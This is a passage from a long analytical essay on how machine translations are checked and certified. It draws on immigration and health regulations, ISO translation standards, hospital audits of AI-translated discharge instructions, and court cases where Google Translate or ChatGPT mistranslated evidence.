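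Newer models could make backtranslation either more or less useful. They make fewer errors when translating back, so there should be fewer false alarms. But they may also be better at inferring what a faulty sentence was supposed to say, which could hide the error. Planted errors are a poor test of this, because a planted "twice a day" is good Spanish and any competent program will translate it faithfully. Natural errors such as the untranslated "once" often leave the sentence slightly odd, so the program is more likely to fix it. The physicians' study is more reassuring. Its errors were natural and Google Translate worked in both directions, yet most of the dangerous errors for which it gives figures were still visible to most physicians. But it had only 28 sentences, which the researchers had chosen partly for their complexity and ambiguous words.

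All three experiments also left out the person who receives the text. The 20 American clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed often check understanding by asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words, a technique called teach-back. *Lost in Translation* similarly advises patients to tell the pharmacist how they intend to take the medicine. This check doesn't require a program to translate the label back. If a patient read *once* on the label as the Spanish word for eleven, they could count out a day's tablets and the pharmacist would see the mistake.

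## What a signature certifies and who is answerable

Like the pharmacist with the Spanish label, an immigration officer who receives a birth certificate in Portuguese probably can't read the original. The officer also has too many files to investigate each translation, so the US immigration service relies on certification, a signed statement by a named person that the translation is complete and accurate.

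### Two American rules

The requirement is a single sentence of federal regulation, 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), in *Immigration Benefit Requests; USCIS Filing Requirements; Biometric Requirements; Availability of Records* (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, version of June 4, 2026). Anyone who submits a foreign-language document must include a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that he or she is competent to translate from that language into English.

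Nobody tests the translator's competence. MIT's advice page *Translations* explains that applicants don't have to hire a professional. They may even translate their own documents, as long as someone else who understands both texts certifies the result.

The regulation doesn't mention machine translation. If MIT's advice is right, an applicant could presumably have a chatbot write the English and ask a bilingual friend to compare it with the original and sign. But the regulation asks for a certificate from "the translator", and it's unclear whether a friend who compared the two texts counts as the translator. An officer who sees only the signature can't tell whether the signer translated the document or checked a chatbot's translation.

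The applicant makes a stronger promise than the translator. By signing the application, applicants certify under penalty of perjury that all the evidence they submit with it is true and correct, which presumably includes the translations. An applicant who speaks little English is therefore vouching for a text they can't read.

The immigration courts require less than the immigration service does. Under eCFR's *Translation of documents*, the translator certifies that the translation is true and accurate to the best of his or her abilities. A translator who honestly misread a date could sign that statement truthfully, but the same translator's certificate for the immigration service would be wrong.

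The US health rule, 45 CFR 92.201, requires a review but no signature. It applies to "covered entities", such as hospitals that receive federal money. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires them to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care. They must also do this if accuracy is essential, as it is on a medicine label, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

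*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out who counts as a qualified translator. The translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, be able to translate accurately and impartially, and follow the profession's ethical principles. An employee's own claim to know the language isn't enough, although the immigration service accepts such a claim.

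In an emergency, staff may use a machine translation immediately and have a qualified translator check it as soon as practicable. The later check can't undo treatment already given, but it might reveal a misunderstood allergy before the next dose.

The health rule makes the hospital responsible for getting the review done. A patient can complain to HHS about the hospital without knowing who the reviewer is.

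HHS has required such reviews for some time. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reported that an earlier version required a qualified translator to review automated translations for accuracy and edit them as needed. The current requirement survived a court challenge in October 2025, when a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin, which include the language requirements. In July, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact" liability, which covers policies that harm one group more than others without intent to discriminate. That could weaken some complaints about language access, but it concerns a separate regulation, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

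### Sworn translators in Germany and Spain

Germany and Spain restrict who may sign an official translation. German states authorise translators, who usually take an oath. Section 142 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order a translation from an authorised translator. If the translator certifies it as correct and complete, the court presumes that it is, though either side may try to prove otherwise. Someone who doesn't read the source language is unlikely to notice an error they could challenge.

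In Spain the foreign ministry appoints sworn translators, mostly by examination, and their signature and stamp make a translation official. An authority that doubts a translation can ask the ministry's language office to review it. Article 459 of the Spanish criminal code punishes court interpreters and experts who maliciously give a false translation, with penalties that include a ban from the profession for six to twelve years. An honest mistake isn't malicious, so the threat deters fraud much more than carelessness.

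Both systems give a court better grounds for trusting the signer than the American immigration rule does. A sworn translator has shown some ability before signing and has a professional status to lose. But the exam, possibly taken many years ago, tests the translator and doesn't check each later translation, so a sworn translator could still overlook a "not" in a contract.

### What the ISO standards require

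Translation companies also follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. ISO 17100, published in 2015, covers translation by people. It defines four separate operations that customers easily confuse, as the editing company EditFast notes in *Translated Text Polishing Editing and Proofreading Services*. The table applies them to the label *Tome una tableta dos veces al día*, which doubles the dose.

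| Operation | What happens | Would it catch *dos veces*? |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The translator examines their own translation | Perhaps, if they look at the source again |
| Revision | Someone compares the translation with the source | Yes, if they are attentive |
| Review | Someone reads only the translation | Only if they know the right dose |
| Proofreading | Someone corrects the revised translation before it goes out | Almost certainly not |

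ISO 17100 requires translations to be revised by someone other than the translator, and the customer can't waive this step, according to *What is ISO 17100*, an explanation of the standard by the translation company Tomedes. Text United's *What is a revision in a translation project?* quotes the reviser's duty to correct any errors or recommend corrections for the translator to make.

ISO 18587, not ISO 17100, applies to machine translations that someone has post-edited. It defines full post-editing as editing that produces something comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing only has to make the text comprehensible (ISO, 2017). Its requirements concern full post-editing and cover both the process and the post-editor's competence. At the end, a project manager confirms that the work meets the agreed specifications, a check that someone could do without reading either language.

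A human translation under ISO 17100 therefore gets a translator and a reviser, while a machine translation under ISO 18587 may get only a post-editor. The post-editor is the second reader if the machine counts as the translator, but may also be the only person who has tried to understand the source. Post-editors also introduce errors of their own, as they did in the French experiment. These seem good reasons to have someone else read the result, at least for important texts.

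The introduction to the 2017 standard also states that no machine translation system produces output equal to human translation, and that the final quality therefore depends on the human translators. Gemini's results at WMT in 2025 showed that this is no longer true for most of the language pairs. For those languages, the text may already be "comparable to human translation" before the post-editor changes it, so meeting the definition is not evidence that the post-editor found any errors.

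ISO is revising both standards. The draft of the new ISO 18587 has a broader title that refers to "non-human translation output". DIN (2026), the German standards body, invited public comments on the draft from September 11 to November 11, 2026. The table of contents published by DIN lists annexes on large language models, automatic post-editing and machine quality estimation. It also lists a separate clause on revision, which the 2017 edition did not have. If the final text makes revision compulsory, post-edited translations will get a second reader, as human translations already do.

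ATC, a British association of translation companies, explains that the new structure follows ISO 17100 because the process and quality should be similar whether a person or a machine writes the first version. The draft also adds guidance on deciding whether a text is suitable for machine translation. This could matter more than the rules for editing, since a company that rejects an unsuitable text at the start doesn't have to rely on a post-editor to fix the translation.

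The revision of ISO 17100 is at a much earlier stage. The Albanian standards body DPS says the project was registered on July 22, 2025, and ISO still lists it as an approved work item. In *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, Balbo expects significant changes in response to new technology. The committee will have to decide whether to keep excluding post-edited machine translation, now that so much professional work starts with a machine draft.

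### What a signature does

A signature requirement can keep out people who aren't competent to do the work. It does this well if someone tests prospective signers first, as in Spain, and badly if they only have to declare themselves competent. Even a declaration may deter a few people who know they would be lying.

Signing also gives people a reason to be careful, but the reason may be weak. Suppose a reviewer earns $25 for each page they sign, 2% of pages contain a serious error, and half an hour of careful reading would catch half of these errors. If an error gets through, there is a 5% chance that someone notices it and traces it to the reviewer, who then loses $10,000 in damages and future work. Signing without reading costs the reviewer, on average,

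0.02 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $10 per page.

Careful reading would halve this, saving the reviewer $5, which is little for half an hour's work. If the chance of discovery were 50%, it would save $50.

The numbers are invented, and most reviewers are more conscientious than this one. But the example shows why liability is a weaker incentive for translators than for bridge engineers: a reader may never discover that a translation is bad, whereas a bridge collapse is obvious to everyone. Better machine translation weakens the incentive further. If only 0.2% of pages had a serious error, careful reading would save the reviewer 50 cents.

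The signature also identifies someone who has to answer for an error. That helps a court or a customer find out what happened, and it lets a company stop using a reviewer who keeps missing errors. The health rule gets a similar result without a signature, because everyone knows which hospital handed over the leaflet.

A signature can help the victim of a bad translation get compensation, but it doesn't guarantee any. The signer may have no insurance, or a contract that limits liability to the price of the job. An immigrant whose application fails because of a $25 translation might get back only $25. Compensation also usually comes after the harm, so it helps a company with a faulty contract much more than a patient who took 11 tablets.

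None of these functions measures how accurate the signed text is. Suppose a translator certifies 100 leaflets, and three of them give the wrong dose. All 100 certificates have the same wording and the same signature, so a pharmacist can't use them to find the three or to tell whether the translator's error rate is 3% or 0.3%. To measure that rate, somebody would have to re-examine a sample of the translator's work or plant errors in it.

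A signature can still be indirect evidence of accuracy. If a translation company regularly tested its reviewers and let only the best ones sign, its certificates would deserve more trust than those of a company that didn't. But the tests would supply that evidence, and the company could publish their results with or without a signature.

### Blame without control

Some people think that a human signature on a machine's work can be worse than useless. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title term for situations in which a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and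 the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, the public account focused on the operators' mistakes, although the automated systems had left them with confusing information.

This could happen in translation. In the experiment at the insurance company, reviewers had an average of 36 seconds per segment, and three of the ten ran out of time. If a company set that pace and also made its reviewers certify the result, they would be answerable for errors they had no realistic chance of finding. The company would get a good deal of protection but little checking. It might also stop looking for better safeguards, because its records would show that a qualified human had approved every page.

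More time would remove only part of the problem. If a lease says rent is due "bimonthly", the reviewer needs the payment schedule to know whether that means twice a month or every two months. If translations go straight to the printer after review, the reviewer needs the power to stop one. To have real control, a reviewer must also be able to refuse to sign without losing the next job, and many freelancers probably can't.

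The main argument for requiring a signature is that people behave differently when they know they will have to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. This suggests that a signature can improve a review, even if the reviewer is reluctant to sign.

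An earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) weakens the case. Telling the pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. If translators resemble the pilots, a signature would make a conscientious translator only slightly more careful and might not do much for a careless one. I know of no reason to think that translators are more like the students than like the pilots.

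Both sides may be right about different errors. Accountability could plausibly reduce errors caused by inattention, which a second reading often fixes. It wouldn't help with errors that nearly every reviewer misses, such as the wrong acronyms in the experiment with highlights, unless it also led someone to give reviewers more information or time.

Somebody has to be liable for errors in a translation, and a model can't be, because it has no money to pay damages and no license to lose. But that doesn't mean the liable person should be a reviewer. The company that sells the translation or the hospital that uses it could accept liability instead. A seller could promise a fixed payment for every serious error a customer proves, and decide whether human review is the cheapest way to keep those payments down. This would put the cost of errors on the party that chooses the model, sets the deadlines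 and pays the reviewers.

The law may move some way in this direction. An EU directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so its makers can be liable for defects without proof of negligence. The rules are due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help someone who lost money on a mistranslated contract. A court also might not treat one wrong sentence as a defect in the software.

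### Buying a signature for AI output

Several companies now sell human approval as an add-on to AI translation. The customer uploads a document, a model translates it, and for an extra fee a person reads the result. MachineTranslation.com offers such human verification. Other companies provide a signed certificate for immigration offices, universities or courts.

A signature's value to the customer depends on how the signer checked the translation. A "human-verified" translation may have had a full revision, in which a bilingual reader compared every sentence with the source, or a review, in which someone read only the English and found that it sounded fine. A review is quicker and cheaper, but it would miss most of the fluent errors that current models make. Customers should ask which of the two they are paying for, and whether the reader may correct the text or only approve it.

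The word "certified" also causes confusion because it has three meanings. A certified translation comes with a signed statement about that particular text. A certified translator has passed an exam. A company with ISO 17100 certification has shown an auditor that it follows the standard's procedures. The standard excludes post-edited machine translation, so the certificate doesn't cover AI output that the company's staff have corrected. A website could truthfully use the word in all three senses and still give customers the false impression that someone had measured the text's accuracy.

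A signature can still be worth paying for, because an immigration office may reject even a perfect translation without one. A buyer who also wants an accurate text should pay for someone to compare the translation with the source, and treat the signature as proof of who made the comparison.

### Does every text need a reviewer?

Translators' organisations generally want a qualified person to be responsible for important translations. An article published by the American Translators Association argues that a reviser needs both the source text and the translation, and should be at least as qualified as the translator in the subject as well as the languages. That rule made sense for colleagues checking each other's work. It is harder to apply to a model that translates some texts better than many of its potential revisers, though a reviser who knows the subject well can still catch some of its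 mistakes.

Translators also have a financial interest in compulsory review, and companies that sell AI translation have a financial interest in avoiding it. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond what the two groups say about themselves, though they don't make either group's arguments wrong.

Even the US health department doesn't want a person to review everything. Its Office for Civil Rights accepts that not all documents carry the same risk to patients. *Introduction to translation technology*, a US government guide, describes machine translation as accurate for simple and routine text but less reliable for complex or idiomatic language. ISO also assumes, in its definition of light post-editing, that some readers need only a comprehensible text.

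The cost of review is a good reason to review selectively. With the invented figures used above, a careful reviewer who charges $25 a page would catch one serious error in every 100 pages, at a cost of $2,500. That is worth paying for a drug leaflet that thousands of patients will read, but not for a cafeteria menu, unless the menu lists allergens. If the model made a tenth as many serious errors, the cost would rise to $25,000 per error caught, which would still be worth paying if the error could kill someone.

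Someone has to decide which texts are low-risk before knowing where the errors are. An appointment reminder looks routine, but if it includes "do not eat or drink after midnight" and the translation drops the "not", the operation could be cancelled or the anaesthetic could be dangerous. A hospital could sort sentences by risk instead of whole documents, so that a reviewer checks every instruction about food, medicines and doses but skips directions to the parking lot.

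For machine translations that nobody has to review, the HHS letter advises warning patients that the text may contain errors. The warning is honest, but a patient who can't read the English original has no way to act on it. It would be much more useful if it included the phone number of someone at the hospital who reads both languages.

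## Audits, surveys and cases from real use

A hospital that has people review only its riskiest translations needs to know how often the others are wrong. It can estimate this with an audit, in which experts count the errors in a sample of real texts. A survey of how people work is cheaper, but it depends on what they choose to report. Court judgments and news reports describe single failures in detail.

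### Early audits of Google Translate

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested Google Translate on 100 sets of discharge instructions typed by emergency-department staff. It translated all 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese, human translators translated them back into English, and clinicians compared the two English versions. They judged 8% of the Spanish sentences and 19% of the Chinese sentences inaccurate. About 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese sentences could have caused significant harm.

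Patients get a whole sheet of instructions, though, and these sheets averaged about 6.5 sentences. If each sentence independently has a chance *p* of containing a harmful error, the chance that a sheet of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

That gives about 14% of the Spanish sheets and 41% of the Chinese ones. Errors probably cluster in badly written sheets, so the real shares were likely somewhat lower.

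In one sheet, "hold the kidney medicine" meant that the patient should stop taking it until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. The phrase was translated into Spanish as an instruction to keep the medicine, and into Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening.

Other errors came from typos by staff. Someone wrote "low back stain" for "low back strain", a slip an English reader would hardly notice, and Google translated "stain" literally. Among sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, 41% of the Chinese translations were inaccurate, more than twice the overall rate. Proofreading the English first is therefore an easy safeguard, and it requires no knowledge of the other language.

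The audit may have missed some errors. Human translators can repair a mistake while translating back, just as software can, and a second translator looked only at the backtranslations that seemed wrong.

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tested more languages with fewer sentences. Twenty bilingual volunteers with no medical or linguistic training read translations of 20 common instructions and explained in English what each one meant. The translations kept the original meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 82% in Chinese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian translations, so that figure is rough.

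A sentence advising patients to take ibuprofen for pain was translated into Armenian as advice to take an "anti-tank missile". That error is famous but probably not very dangerous, since any patient would notice the mistake. A more dangerous Chinese translation turned Coumadin, a blood thinner, into "soybean", and said that the patient's soybean level was too high and they should take no more. A patient could easily believe this, stop eating soy and keep taking Coumadin.

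### Hospital audits of newer systems

Two of the researchers behind the 2019 audit later helped test ChatGPT-4 and a newer version of Google Translate. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google about 80%, according to the review *Beyond translation*. Up to 6% of the instruction sheets contained a potentially harmful error.

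None of these audits included human translations for comparison. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) had a machine and professionals translate the same 34 real instruction sheets from Seattle Children's Hospital. Other professional translators scored both versions, divided into 148 sections, without being told which was which. The table shows how often they found an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

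| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, machine | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine did about as well as the professionals. For whole sheets, the counts were eight against four out of 34, a difference that could be chance. In the other three languages the machine did far worse, and almost every Somali sheet had a serious error. One translation told parents to check the position of a "test tube" before each feeding, when the English meant a feeding tube through the nose. Another warned that surgery could cause "changes in poetry" instead of changes in sensation.

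The professionals' results are also worrying, since between 12% and 59% of their sheets had at least one error that could affect care. Different people scored each language and may have had different standards, so the table is better for comparing machine with professional translation than for comparing Somali with Chinese. The scorers may also have recognised the machine's style and judged it more harshly.

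This audit tested Microsoft's dedicated translator. The hospital's staff had chosen it over an LLM after trying two sheets per language, partly because they feared an LLM would make things up. It's unclear whether that was the safer choice.

Another audit found a similar weakness in an LLM. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, asked 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers to rate translations of 20 texts into six languages. ChatGPT-4o's translations were about as good as professional ones in Spanish and Bengali. In Armenian, their overall quality averaged only 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations, and they were also poor in Somali. The Bengali result was surprising because researchers usually count Bengali among the languages with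 little digital text. A hospital therefore can't safely guess which languages a model handles well and should test each one it needs.

The choice of model matters too, but rankings differ between small studies. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026), experts rated Gemini's translations of five breast-scan reports highest and ChatGPT's lowest. The paper recommends that a radiologist review every translation, because a mistake about which breast has the lesion, or about its size, changes what the patient understands.

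The figures from different audits aren't directly comparable. Martos and colleagues counted an error as serious even if it might only delay care, which helps explain why 24% of their Spanish sheets had a serious error while Kong and colleagues found at most 6%. The audits also used different texts, scorers and software.

All of these audits also tested software that is now old. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) was published in April 2026, but its translations came from the tools available in September 2024. Current models very likely do better, perhaps much better in languages such as Somali and Armenian, where the older tools had so much room to improve. A hospital that wants to know how well its current model performs will probably have to run its own audit.

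### When an audit finds no errors

The best result comes from *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated 100 randomly chosen instruction sheets into Spanish, and two physicians and two medical interpreters scored the results. Only one translation scored low enough to need a second look, because it used *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". On review, that turned out to be one of the normal Spanish terms, so the audit found no unacceptable translations.

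The true rate could be as high as about 3% even though none of the 100 sheets was unacceptable. If a share *p* of all sheets is unacceptable, a random sample of *n* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing none. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. A hospital that issued 50,000 Spanish sheets a year could have 1,500 unacceptable ones and still have about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 100.

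Smaller audits rule out even less. Wu and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in translations by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none in ChatGPT-4's. But they tested only four texts in three languages, or 12 translations per tool. Even if we treat these as a random sample, finding no such errors would be compatible with 22% of ChatGPT-4's translations containing them.

The scorers in an audit can also overlook errors, as the professional editors did in the experiments with planted errors. If scorers notice a share *d* of the bad translations, the upper limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). With 100 sheets and scorers who notice half, the limit would be 6%. Scorers who know they are in an audit may notice more than half. Auditors could measure the share by mixing in some translations with known errors, though Carreras Tartak and colleagues don't report doing so.

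The result is still encouraging, because a 2024 model with a carefully developed prompt translated real emergency instructions into Spanish with few or no serious errors. The same result may be harder to get in a language where the hospital has only one or two people who can score the translations.

### A language model as the editor

Audits of translation companies can test how translations are checked, as well as the translations themselves. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) studied a system in which an LLM corrects another program's translation. The LLM receives the source, the translation, a style guide and examples of earlier human-approved translations. Both authors work for the translation company Welocalize, which built the system.

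The study compared five ways of translating business texts from English into ten languages. Automatic metrics scored 71,262 segments, and 60 professional translators judged a sample of 6,618 without knowing which system had produced each version. In the table, "Google plus LLM editor" means that an LLM edited a draft from Google Translate. "Production setup" means that the LLM edited a mix of machine drafts and the company's stored translations. The last column shows the number of major and critical errors per segment in texts about medical devices.

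| System | Ranked in top place | Share of all errors | Share of major and critical errors | Severe errors per medical-device segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google plus LLM editor | 57% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 0.22 |
| Production setup plus LLM editor | 47% | 19.1% | 21.7% | 0.33 |
| Google Translate alone | 44% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 0.33 |
| LLM translating directly | 41% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 0.30 |
| DeepL alone | 38% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 0.35 |

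The first and third rows start from the same Google translations, so comparing them shows the effect of the LLM editor. The editor reduced errors by about 23% and severe errors by about 32%. In the medical-device texts, it removed about a third of the severe errors and left roughly one for every four or five segments, though that count may include the same error marked by more than one annotator. A second model was therefore a useful check, but it left about two-thirds of the severe errors for a person to find.

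Some of the gain may come from the style guides and examples, which Google Translate didn't have. But the same LLM also had them when it translated directly, and translators ranked those translations slightly below Google's. This LLM seems to have done better editing a draft than translating from scratch. Nunziatini and Speroni don't name the model, and another one might give a different result.

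The production setup did worse because of its drafts. Translation companies keep a database of past translations, called a translation memory. If a new sentence is similar to an old one, the software can offer the old translation as a draft, called a "fuzzy match". Fuzzy matches made up 19% of the segments in the production setup but contained 33% of its severe errors.

Suppose the database has *Tome dos tabletas una vez al día* ("Take two tablets once a day") and the new label says "Take one tablet once a day". The fuzzy match is excellent Spanish written by a professional, and only the dose is wrong. An LLM instructed to follow approved translations might well leave the dose unchanged. Automatic metrics wouldn't have revealed the problem to the company, since the production setup had the highest BLEU score of the five.

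### How often people review, and what it costs

The annual European Language Industry Survey put the use of machine translation at more than 30% of professional translation businesses in 2023, 40% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025, according to *The status of post-editing in the language industry*. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 90–98% of survey respondents who use machine translation or LLMs say they check the output by doing "some level of post-editing".

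"Some level" could mean a careful comparison with the source or a glance at the first paragraph. Someone who edits one text in ten could truthfully answer yes. Such a survey would also have counted the nearly worthless checks of Spanish labels at the Bronx pharmacies.

People may also exaggerate how much they review, because customers pay them partly for that review. The surveys mostly reach people in the translation business and don't cover users such as a nurse who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot during a night shift. That translation is much less likely to be reviewed. Even an honest answer about how often people check doesn't show how many errors they find.

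Vendor surveys have similar problems. MultiLingual's *TransPerfect Releases 2026 Business Outlook Report* describes a translation company's survey of 96 business leaders, in which 69% were "actively piloting" AI or had embedded it in their operations. A firm trying a chatbot in one department counts the same as one using AI for all its contracts.

Timing people at work gives better evidence of how long review takes. Brewster and colleagues timed professional linguists translating short hospital texts from scratch, and linguists correcting ChatGPT-4o's translations of the same texts, which averaged 75 words.

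| Language | Minutes to correct ChatGPT-4o | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| **All six** | **7.1** | **16.8** |

Correcting the AI translations took less than half as long on average as professional translation, and the results were at least as good. Evaluators preferred the corrected version in 46.5% of cases and the professional translation in 28.4%. In Armenian, where ChatGPT-4o's output was poor, correcting it saved hardly any time.

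The Somali review time is suspiciously short. ChatGPT-4o's Somali was also poor, yet the linguists spent under four minutes on each text, less than half the time spent on the much better Spanish. The corrected Somali scored lower than the professional translations for both completeness and fluency, so the linguists may have worked too fast to find every error. Review time seems to depend on the reviewer's habits as well as on the number of errors.

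At these speeds, 1,000 words take about 95 minutes to correct and 225 to translate from scratch. Assuming a linguist earns $40 an hour, correction costs about $63 and translation $150. Nunziatini and Speroni paid about $0.40 per 600 segments for direct LLM translation and $1.00 for Google Translate. Their segments averaged just under eight words, so the LLM cost about 9 cents per 1,000 words and Google about 21 cents. Having a person correct the LLM's translation would cost roughly 700 times as much as producing it.

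The blogger rawveg argues in *The Fluency Trap* that producing a translation has become almost free while the cost of checking it hasn't changed. That is true of the price of careful reading, but it leaves out what customers used to pay. A company that used to pay $150 for a human translation saves more than half by paying 9 cents for a machine translation and $63 to have it corrected. For someone who previously had no translation, the $63 is a large extra cost, and it is tempting to skip the correction.

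Many hospitals are in the second position. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. The other 92% presumably got English. For them, an unreviewed translation could be better than English instructions, or it could be worse if it reverses an instruction that a relative would have read correctly in English. Giving patients both versions, as Khoong and colleagues recommend, lets the relative read the original too.

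Delay is an obstacle too, along with money and editing time. Martos and colleagues note that hospitals usually wait several days for a professional translation, or 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases. Even if a linguist can correct a sheet in seven minutes, the correction comes too late if the patient has gone home before the linguist opens it. A hospital could gain more by paying someone to be available at discharge time than by making each review faster.

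### Police searches and a Facebook post

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on the blog The Professional Interpreter, describes several failures that ended up in court. Its author has a professional interest in the subject, but the cases help readers work out which check was missing.

In September 2017 a Kansas trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, and used Google Translate to ask "Can I search the car?" The program produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora answered yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal court decided that he hadn't clearly consented to a search, and excluded the drugs from evidence.

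A backtranslation would have revealed this error. When someone later put the Spanish back into Google Translate, it returned "Can I find the car?" The trooper could have checked this way in seconds, and the odd English should have made him stop, just as backtranslations led most of the physicians to withhold the riskiest discharge instructions. He could then have asked "Can I look inside your car for drugs?", which is much harder to mistranslate.

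In December 2018, a Pennsylvania trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, communicated by passing a phone with Google Translate back and forth. The app left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into English about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. Despite these signs that the translation was failing, the trooper continued and got what he took for permission to search the luggage and the car. In *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2021), an appeals court agreed with the trial court that the driver hadn't knowingly and voluntarily consented.

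The English was visibly nonsense, so no new check was needed here. The trooper also had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them. When police ask a question in almost the same words every day, a department can pay for one careful translation and reuse it thousands of times, which makes the cost of review per stop negligible.

Police in Israel arrested a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 over a Facebook post. The post showed him beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "Good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers in the past. The police questioned him for several hours before discovering the mistake. According to reports from the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest.

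Comparing translations could have made this worse, because the Hebrew and English versions more or less agreed. Both came from the same system and shared its mistake. Backtranslation wouldn't have helped officers who couldn't read Arabic. No Arabic speaker checked the translation before the arrest, though doing so would have taken only a few seconds.

### A broadcaster's subtitles and a witness's letter

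The Japanese public broadcaster NHK used Google Translate to produce subtitles in several languages. In February 2025 the subtitles used the Chinese name, Diaoyu, for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. NHK then ended the service.

This error is unusual because the translation referred to the right islands. Many of the checks described so far test for a change of meaning, so they could easily have missed it. A backtranslation might have restored the Japanese name. The choice between the names is political, and NHK could have settled it in advance with a glossary rule that "Senkaku" must stay "Senkaku". A program can enforce such a rule on live subtitles, where a human reviewer has no time to read each line before it appears. A glossary can't cover every potentially embarrassing translation, but the name of a disputed territory is an obvious entry to include.

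A British asylum case shows how a bilingual checker can miss something that any English reader could see. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, reports an October 5, 2026 decision by the First-tier Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals. A witness known as YR had written a letter to support a man's claim for protection. YR first told the judge that he had help writing it and that his daughter had translated it into English.

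The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or give it "more neutral wording", which was plainly a chatbot's message to its user. When the judge asked about it, YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it. His daughter had then compared the English with his original to check that the meaning was the same.

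She may have done this conscientiously. Someone who checks each Arabic sentence against the English will find omissions and mistranslations, but can miss an extra English sentence that has no Arabic source. A complete comparison also requires tracing each English sentence back to the Arabic. It's also possible that she saw the extra sentence and thought it harmless, or that YR copied the text again after she had checked it. The extracts Lee quotes don't show which of these happened.

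The appellant's solicitors had a much easier task, because they only had to read the letter to the end and didn't need Arabic. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice the sentence instead of the solicitors who filed the letter. The family may have assumed that the lawyers would read the letter, and the lawyers may have assumed that the family had dealt with the translation.

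The stray sentence exposed how little the tribunal knew about how the letter was made until the judge asked. The letter had no statement of truth, and YR's first answer had left out ChatGPT. Nobody argued that using ChatGPT made the letter weaker evidence, given that a person had been involved in the translation, and the stray sentence is no sign that the rest was wrong. A short signed note of who translated the text and who compared it, similar to the certificate that American immigration officers require, would have made the questions unnecessary.

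### Why cases can't give an error rate

Each of these cases became public because somebody found the error and had a reason to record it. Cruz-Zamora could challenge his search only because the trooper had found drugs and prosecutors had charged him. A driver who misunderstood the same question but had nothing in the car would have driven away, and no court would have examined the Spanish translation.

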